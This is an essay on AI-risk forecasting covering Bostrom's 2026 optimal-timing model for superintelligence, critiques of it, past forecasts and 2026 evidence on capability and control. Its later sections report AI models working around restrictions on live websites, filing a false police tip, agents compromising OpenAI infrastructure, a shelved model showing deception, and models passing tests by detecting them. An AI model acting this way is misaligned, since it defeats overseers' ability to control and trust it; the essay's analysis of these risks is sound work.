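The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan looked for a position between the common views that superintelligence will remake society and that things can stay much as they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, the same week as Christiano's lectures, they called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argued that changes in people and organizations, more than those abilities, would determine how fast AI affects the world. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to train its staff, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

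They took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, but did not assume that this must end in superintelligence. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended tasks. Governing a country and defeating an army are open-ended tasks, so if the chasm is real, the hundreds of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano are weaker evidence of an approaching takeover than they seem.

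They therefore wanted to reform institutions and called society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defense against AI risks. Brown and Duguid had similarly told Joy in 2000 not to leave society out. People can support resilience without agreeing about superintelligence, because safer software and better preparation for epidemics would help against criminals as well as against a hostile machine.

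The argument is convincing about harms that spread as people adopt AI. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, who worried about what could happen inside AI companies, where researchers already use each new system to build the next without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. He also argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that left people little chance of competing with it. Whether he is right depends largely on how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to the outside world.

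The habits and procedures that delay the use of AI in an office also delay the laws, inspections and repairs that would make society more resilient. Institutions may have time to adopt AI and make these changes if machines improve over decades, but if Christiano's three years are closer to the truth, many of the reforms that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend would arrive too late unless governments made them much faster than usual.

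## Nick Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to build

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that cured disease and aging could save many of them, so anyone who wants to delay building one has to weigh those deaths against the risk that it kills everyone. Bostrom calculated this tradeoff in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which he had not done in "Astronomical Waste" (2003).

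Bostrom took a "person-affecting" view, counting only people who are alive now. He left future generations for a possible later paper. He also ignored possibilities he found harder to reason about, such as digital minds with moral status. He wrote that his results alone do not imply support for any particular policy.

Some writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom preferred to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will die soon without it, and has to decide whether to wait for a more skillful surgeon.

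### Building now or never

Bostrom assumed that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence ended aging, their death rate might stay at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

Let *x* be the chance that building superintelligence at once kills everyone. Building it gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never building it gives 40. Building is therefore better when:

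(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The limit is so high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. Bostrom posted a version of the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, to the online forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and the rest still lived 40, the average would be 53.6 years, and the limit would fall to about 25 percent.

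Bostrom told another commenter that, under his assumptions, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. He said he did not mean that a 97 percent risk was "acceptable."

### How long to wait for more safety

People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−kt) after *t* years of safety work. A launch in year *t* then gives a life expectancy of:

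E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

To find the best date, set the derivative to zero. Dividing by e^(−m₀t), multiplying by m₁ and writing *p* for the risk at launch gives:

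m₁ − m₀(1 − p) + kp = 0

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Bostrom's appendix gives the equivalent waiting time, t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]. If the starting risk is at or below *p*, launching immediately is best.

The table applies these formulas to a starting risk of 50 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, it goes from 50 percent to 45 and then to 40.5, which makes *k* about 0.105.

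| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | People now alive who die while waiting | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent | None | 700 years |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 18.6 percent | 21 percent | 910 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.4 percent | 9 percent | 1,231 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.0 percent | 4 percent | 1,330 years |

Both slow and fast progress on safety shorten the wait. If researchers cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers it from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and half of them would have lived very long lives if the launch had happened at once, so the delay does more harm than good. If researchers halve the risk every year, waiting is very valuable at first, but after four years little risk is left to remove.

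In Bostrom's calculation, the longest wait worth making before building is about 9.6 years, when researchers cut the risk by roughly 7.5 percent a year. If they cut it by less than about 2.3 percent a year, building immediately is better than waiting.

These results assume steady progress. Researchers who have made little progress for years but expect a breakthrough soon would have good reason to wait for it, even though their current rate of progress suggests launching immediately.

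### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Bostrom then changed several assumptions. He counted each year of life as worth 3 percent less than the year before, and supposed that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. He also assumed that people are averse to risk, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk starts at 50 percent, with each row adding one change to the row above.

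| Assumptions | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future discounted by 3 percent a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People also averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The answer hardly changes with fast progress, but with very slow progress it ranges from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. Discounting matters so much because it reduces the value of a longer life. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which building now is better than never building then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

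Choosing a date this way therefore requires knowing how large the risk is and how fast safety work reduces it. Nobody has measured either, and experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simple model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom noted that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an earlier launch, so he thought that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor one.

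### Moving fast, then pausing

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separated the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. He expected safety work to speed up once researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, several years of slower progress, and then only very slow fundamental research.

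With these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after building AGI. In some cases it is also best to build AGI sooner than planned, so that the period of rapid safety progress begins earlier. Bostrom summarized his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

The formula for the simple model shows why Bostrom expected the pause to be short. When the risk is 20 percent, waiting longer is worthwhile if researchers are cutting it by more than about 9 percent a year. At 5 percent, they have to cut it by 37 percent a year, and at 1 percent, by 91 percent. Few research programs could sustain such rates once the easy gains run out.

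OpenAI had also argued in 2023 that people would learn most from their most capable systems, but that depends on what people can observe in those systems. One version of Bostrom's model includes safety tests and assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system that starts with a 50 percent risk would then pass its first three tests about 30 percent of the time, even with safety work continuing between them. A machine that behaved well because it detected the tests could pass far more often, and people might then end the pause when they most needed it.

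Pausing late also requires people to recognize the right moment. Jack Clark wrote in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife. A person can get hurt by grabbing too early or miss the knife by grabbing too late.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom listed many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
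- Work may move to secret laboratories or less careful countries.
- Governments may exempt military projects, which would then attract more of the research and face less public scrutiny.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, creating an overhang that makes progress explosive when it ends.
- Enforcing the pause may require a powerful system of surveillance and control.
- A temporary pause may become permanent. When the launch date arrives, people may always prefer to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

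One LessWrong commenter objected that most items on the list describe a failed pause and so are not arguments against a successful one. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the list to reject every pause. But people deciding whether to campaign for a pause cannot assume that it will succeed, so they need to know how likely each failure is, which Bostrom did not estimate.

Bostrom found it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought the leader was only a few months ahead, far less than the nine-year delay his simple model gives for a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. For a closer race, he suggested that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI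 centers were idle.

Governments might also pause out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which pausing becomes a state's best choice once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which varies with the gap in capability between rivals. The paper estimates that risk at 15 percent, and counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if people survive. Under Bostrom's simple formula, if the risk starts at 15 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is immediately. A government that fears losing its power might therefore wait when an individual who mainly wants to live longer would not.

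### The missing future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, had left future people out of the calculation. Häggström expected readers to take the paper as advice to hurry, and he thought Bostrom had prepared a way to avoid responsibility by replying that he had only worked out what one moral view implies. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction about how people would quote the paper. Bostrom called Kulveit's prediction "plausible" and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

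The omission changes the answer a great deal. Suppose people care only about whether humanity survives, other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers. By the same reasoning, people should launch when the risk from launching falls to 0.001/(0.001 + k). If that risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait until it is just under 1 percent, which takes about 38 years instead of nine. An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

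One LessWrong commenter reran Bostrom's simple model for people willing to sacrifice 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting eight months maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive. With the sacrifice, the wait grows to 11 years. Their life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch drops from about 19 percent to 6 percent. This is strong evidence that Bostrom's shorter waits depend on giving future people no weight.

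Oliver Habryka, another commenter, compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, a goal he called "deeply sociopathic." He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The comparison with a killer is unfair, since Bostrom counted every living person equally. But the example of earlier generations shows a real weakness in the view, because a generation that gives no weight to its descendants will accept almost any danger to them if it stands to gain enough.

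Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one view in a "moral parliament," where several ethical views each have some influence, so its implications were worth knowing. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but a government can favor its present citizens and still consider extinction much worse than eight billion separate deaths.

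### What living people want

Kulveit also objected that living people want more than long, pleasant lives. He said they also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors waiting, but concern for aging parents favors speed. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and he accepted that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

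Häggström doubted that an average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cited no survey, but if he is right, Bostrom's adjustment for risk is much too small. Someone with the risk aversion Bostrom used would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying. But if they didn't discount future years, they would accept up to a 93 percent risk of death to gain 1,400 years.

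Häggström also complained that Bostrom never mentioned consent. He thought nobody should launch a superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit pointed out that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas in Bostrom's analysis a planner seems to choose for everyone. Bostrom replied that working out the tradeoffs can inform a decision, whoever makes it. But nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, as a patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it. Some people would be better off with a launch in four months and others with one in 13 years, so any date would impose a risk on people who had good reason to refuse it.

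### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom acknowledged that the case for speed also weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence. He wrote that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch it. A commenter complained that he had modeled the speed of safety research in detail but never estimated how likely such a medical advance was.

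Another commenter suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Even a modest chance that this works would reduce what people lose by dying before a launch. Bostrom thought current methods might be good enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

Commenters also worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models include only success and death. If some launches led to such outcomes, people should accept less risk than his formulas give.

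### Earlier reasons for building early

Good's 1965 case for building early was about dangers to humanity as a whole, so it is weaker if the world becomes safer. Bostrom's argument would hold even in a perfectly peaceful world, because people would still grow old and die. But it gives no reason to hurry to ensure humanity's survival, since humanity can continue for a very long time even though every person dies.

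Moravec welcomed a future in which machines carry on human culture without people, but Bostrom counts that future as a complete failure in his calculation. Bostrom also weighs the yearly danger of waiting against the benefit of another year's preparation, which Moravec had not done, though Bostrom had to guess the numbers.

The closest predecessor to Bostrom's calculation is Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for launching immediately because so many people die every day. Yudkowsky saw no danger in the machine then, and Bostrom's formula also gives an immediate launch when the starting risk is zero. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky later became, with a starting risk of 99 percent and no safety progress, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is never to launch. If researchers could cut that risk by 10 percent a year, the best choice would be to wait about 16 years.

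## How the early forecasts compare with the record

Bostrom had to guess the numbers in his 2026 calculation, and by then people had been making similar guesses for more than sixty years. Some named a date for superintelligence or for machines of human ability, some predicted that people would still be unable to control such machines when they arrived, and some did both. Someone can be badly wrong about one and right about the other, so the two predictions need separate checks.

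### The dates

Bostrom's first forecast, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), shows how authors often arrived at a date. It outlined a case for expecting superhuman machines within the first third of the twenty-first century. To estimate the brain's computing power, Bostrom multiplied roughly 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec's work on the retina suggested that 10¹⁴ might be enough. If the speed of supercomputers doubled every 12 to 18 months, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that by about 2012 scientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them. In 2008 he added that a case could also be made against his forecast,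 and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033.

Good made at least four forecasts between 1959 and 1970. In the first, which Muehlhauser quotes, he expected a "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years.

| Author and year | What would arrive | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Failed |
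| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better machines | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Failed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine with many times the capacity of all computer scientists | 2016 to 2044, on the figures he thought more likely | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines that match people in reasoning, perceiving and acting | By 2028 | Open |
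| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Open |

Good made all the failed forecasts. The later authors may have been better forecasters, but they also made their forecasts more recently and most of them looked further ahead, so their forecasts have had less chance to fail. Good looked 16 years ahead in 1962 and 24 years ahead in 1970, whereas Moravec looked 40 years ahead and Bostrom 35. Moravec's forecast will fail in two years if machines still can't perceive and act as well as people do, and Vinge's range ends two years after that.

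The hardware forecasts did much better. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within Bostrom's ranges. Moravec had expected a machine capable of ten trillion operations per second to cost $10 million by 2010. The US Department of Energy ordered a machine of that speed for $85 million, to be ready in 2000. If prices then halved every eighteen months, such a machine would have cost $10 million by about 2005, five years ahead of his forecast.

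Powerful hardware did not quickly lead to human-level ability. Bostrom had blamed the slow progress of the 1970s and 1980s on computers no more powerful than an insect's brain. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used program that could discuss almost any subject, 17 years after Blue Gene/L passed his lower estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. He had allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, which explains part of the gap.

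One of Solomonoff's earlier milestones was a machine that could read and use almost any English text. He gave 1992 to 2020 as the more likely range for it, and language models reached roughly that point in the early 2020s. He also expected someone to find a general theory of problem solving first, but engineers built the language models without one.

### Two studies of past forecasts

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether past excitement about AI should make people discount current forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources for many predictions. He concluded that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, people often quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon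 expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earthmoving equipment and serving customers face to face.

There were also skeptics from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what an IBM computer of the time could eventually do. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that if machines ever became smarter than people and started to take over, it would be "a long way in the future." Muehlhauser thought the optimists might have won him over if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours at the time, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

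He also examined 65 dated forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s and gathered on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He gives 29 for the rest, which would make the total 75. The correct number is probably 19, since that fits both the total of 65 and his remark that the first three groups supplied about 70 percent.

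Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute gathered the forecasts, and Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists, so the collection probably contains too many forecasts from people the contractors already knew about. Those people also read and argued with one another, which means 18 forecasts from them carry much less information than 18 independent ones. Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

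Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had used an earlier version of the collection, with 257 predictions of all kinds. Of these, 95 gave a time for AI of human ability. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years. He and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose:

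- Forecasters might expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives the idea little support.
- AI might always seem to be about 20 years away. This did better, since 34 of the 95 forecasts fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

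Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than other people. They counted 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 non-expert ones in the range of 16 to 25 years. But they had misread their spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column they used recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by who had made them.

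| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Others | 13 percent | 50 percent |
| All | 36 percent | 22 percent |

People who work on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may know more about it, or people who expect success soon may be more likely to choose that work. Forecasts still cluster around 20 years ahead after correcting for this difference, and Good's forecasts of 1959, 1962 and 1970 all fit that pattern.

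Armstrong and Sotala thought such forecasts were likely to be poor because forecasters get almost no feedback to learn from. They also distinguished "grind" from "insight." Managers can often predict how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but nobody can reliably predict when someone will have a new idea. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, as an example that needed insight, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. A forecast based on computing power treats AI as grind, so the forecaster has to show that no new ideas are needed, which many did not try to do.

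### What machines could do by December 2026

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling rate held, they would reach tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

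METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and that the people who set the times lack the background knowledge of a regular employee, so a model with a 27-hour time horizon can't necessarily do every 27-hour job. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR estimates human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but one plausible error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

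Some recent forecasters have worried that they underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) called this forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks.

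Models did worse when success depended on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But these weaknesses matter for control. Good suggested in 1982 that people might ask an ultraintelligent machine to solve the problems of philosophy, and OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on automated researchers to help test other machines.

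OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how much of the company's research can be done by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It estimates that in October, without human help, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development."

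These results show that such systems fail at many tasks that OpenAI's researchers can do in an afternoon, so nobody can yet call them superintelligent. The results also show that machines now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, which Good and Solomonoff expected to set off an intelligence explosion.

METR tried to measure this feedback at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI ability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence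 METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If Solomonoff's model starts in 2025, progress reaches twice its normal speed in about 2030. A doubling in 2026 would be ahead of that schedule, although he modeled the price of computing, while METR assessed the pace of AI progress at one company.

### What people could control by December 2026

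Nobody had shown by then how to control a superintelligence. Bostrom had written in 1998 that if people could not guarantee such machines would be harmless, "they will probably be created nevertheless." Companies were still working toward more capable machines without such a guarantee. OpenAI announced in September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement had to depend on "our ability to preserve human control."

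The available evidence about control comes from machines weaker than superintelligent ones. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

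In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police considered the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." This is a mild form of the problem Wiener described in 1960. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any time but did not know it had a reason to.

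On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and resumed some other work under tighter security. Vinge's doubts about confinement look more reasonable if machines well short of superintelligence can get past a company's barriers. But OpenAI noticed the breach and shut the service down, which Vinge did not expect to be possible with a superhuman machine.

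In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

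The Astra case offers evidence for and against the early forecasts. OpenAI's training produced a model it did not want, which supports the view that people cannot reliably give machines the right aims. But the tests found the problem, and the company gave up a release in a very competitive market. Vinge had expected competition to favor the more dangerous machines, and in this case it did not. The episode does not show whether OpenAI removed the fault from the later model or only made it harder to detect.

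In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder for people to oversee.

These events are hard to compare with the progress in ability. METR measures ability as a length of time, which doubles every few months, but researchers have no comparable scale for control. More reports of bad behavior could mean that models behave worse, that more people use them, or that companies watch them more closely and admit more. Wiener wanted people's understanding to keep pace with their machines, and nobody can yet measure how far behind it is.

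### What the early authors missed

Many early authors imagined people writing a machine's purpose or rules into it directly. Weld and Etzioni wrote rules for software agents, and Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof about the initial program. Engineers now train large neural networks on examples and rewards instead. Bostrom expected machines to learn, but he wrote in 1998 that backpropagation, the usual way to adjust the connections in a network, "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections.

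A few people came closer to describing modern AI. Good expected to teach a neural network by reinforcement. Solomonoff thought a machine would have to learn English because programming every shade of meaning would be too much work for people. In 1961, Shannon suggested that machines able to recognize patterns or translate languages might be organized so that nobody could assign a simple function to any one component. This describes modern neural networks well and helps explain why people find them hard to check.

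Machine learning has eased one of Minsky's worries, that people could not say exactly what they wanted. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can often work out what an ordinary request means. But a model that understands a request may still not obey it, as Anthropic's cases show.

Good, Fredkin and Vinge also gave little attention to the possibility that companies would sell the public a long series of gradually improving machines. Hanson came closer when he argued that many competitors would advance together. Gradual release has let people discover faults while the machines are still too weak to do much damage, as Garfinkel and Christiano later expected. It has also given companies customers and revenue that they would lose by stopping. It reveals less about what happens inside the companies before release, where models already help with research and where OpenAI's breach in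 July occurred.

The people who gave early warnings were mostly on their own. Good's proposed association came to nothing, and Fredkin's colleagues were annoyed when he raised the subject. The early forecasters did not predict that the companies building the machines would employ people to look for reasons not to release them. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such employees can sometimes succeed, though their employer can also overrule them or disband their team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Outside testers have a similar weakness. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence and then to publish it.

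### What the record shows about the order

Good's failed dates show that he misjudged how soon people would build an ultraintelligent machine, not that people will learn to control one first. A delay helps with control only if people use the extra years to work on it, and between 1978 and 2000 hardly anyone did. The main arguments that control will come second also do not depend on Good's dates. Wiener argued from the speed of machines, and Yudkowsky from the extra requirements that a safe machine has to meet.

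A missed date still matters. Suppose someone in 1962 thought that people would learn to control superintelligence in some year from 2001 to 2100, each equally likely. If the machine had arrived in 1978, it would certainly have come first. The table shows the chance that it comes first if it arrives at the end of a later year.

| Arrival of superintelligence | Chance that it comes before control, as judged in 1962 | The same chance, judged at the end of 2026 with control still unsolved |
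|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70 percent | 95 percent |
| 2045 | 55 percent | 74 percent |
| 2060 | 40 percent | 54 percent |

Moving the arrival of superintelligence from 1978 to 2030 lowers the chance that it comes before a way to control it from 100 to 70 percent. But the years from 2001 to 2026 have passed without a solution. That leaves 74 years in which one could be found, 70 of them after 2030, so the chance rises to 95 percent. If superintelligence is still decades away, it is much less certain to come first.

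The example assumes that the arrival of capable machines does not affect how soon people learn to control them. OpenAI and Goertzel argued that people learn most about control by studying capable machines. If they are right, a long delay before such machines exist helps less than the table suggests, and a slow final stage helps more.

Neither superintelligence nor a way to control it exists yet, so today's failures of control do not prove that superintelligence will come first. Companies may learn from faults such as those in GPT-6.1 Astra and correct them in time. Some incidents also reflect carelessness, such as giving a model live internet access during a test, which a company can fix without new theory. But a year without incidents would not prove that control will come first, since a machine might behave well only while people could stop it.
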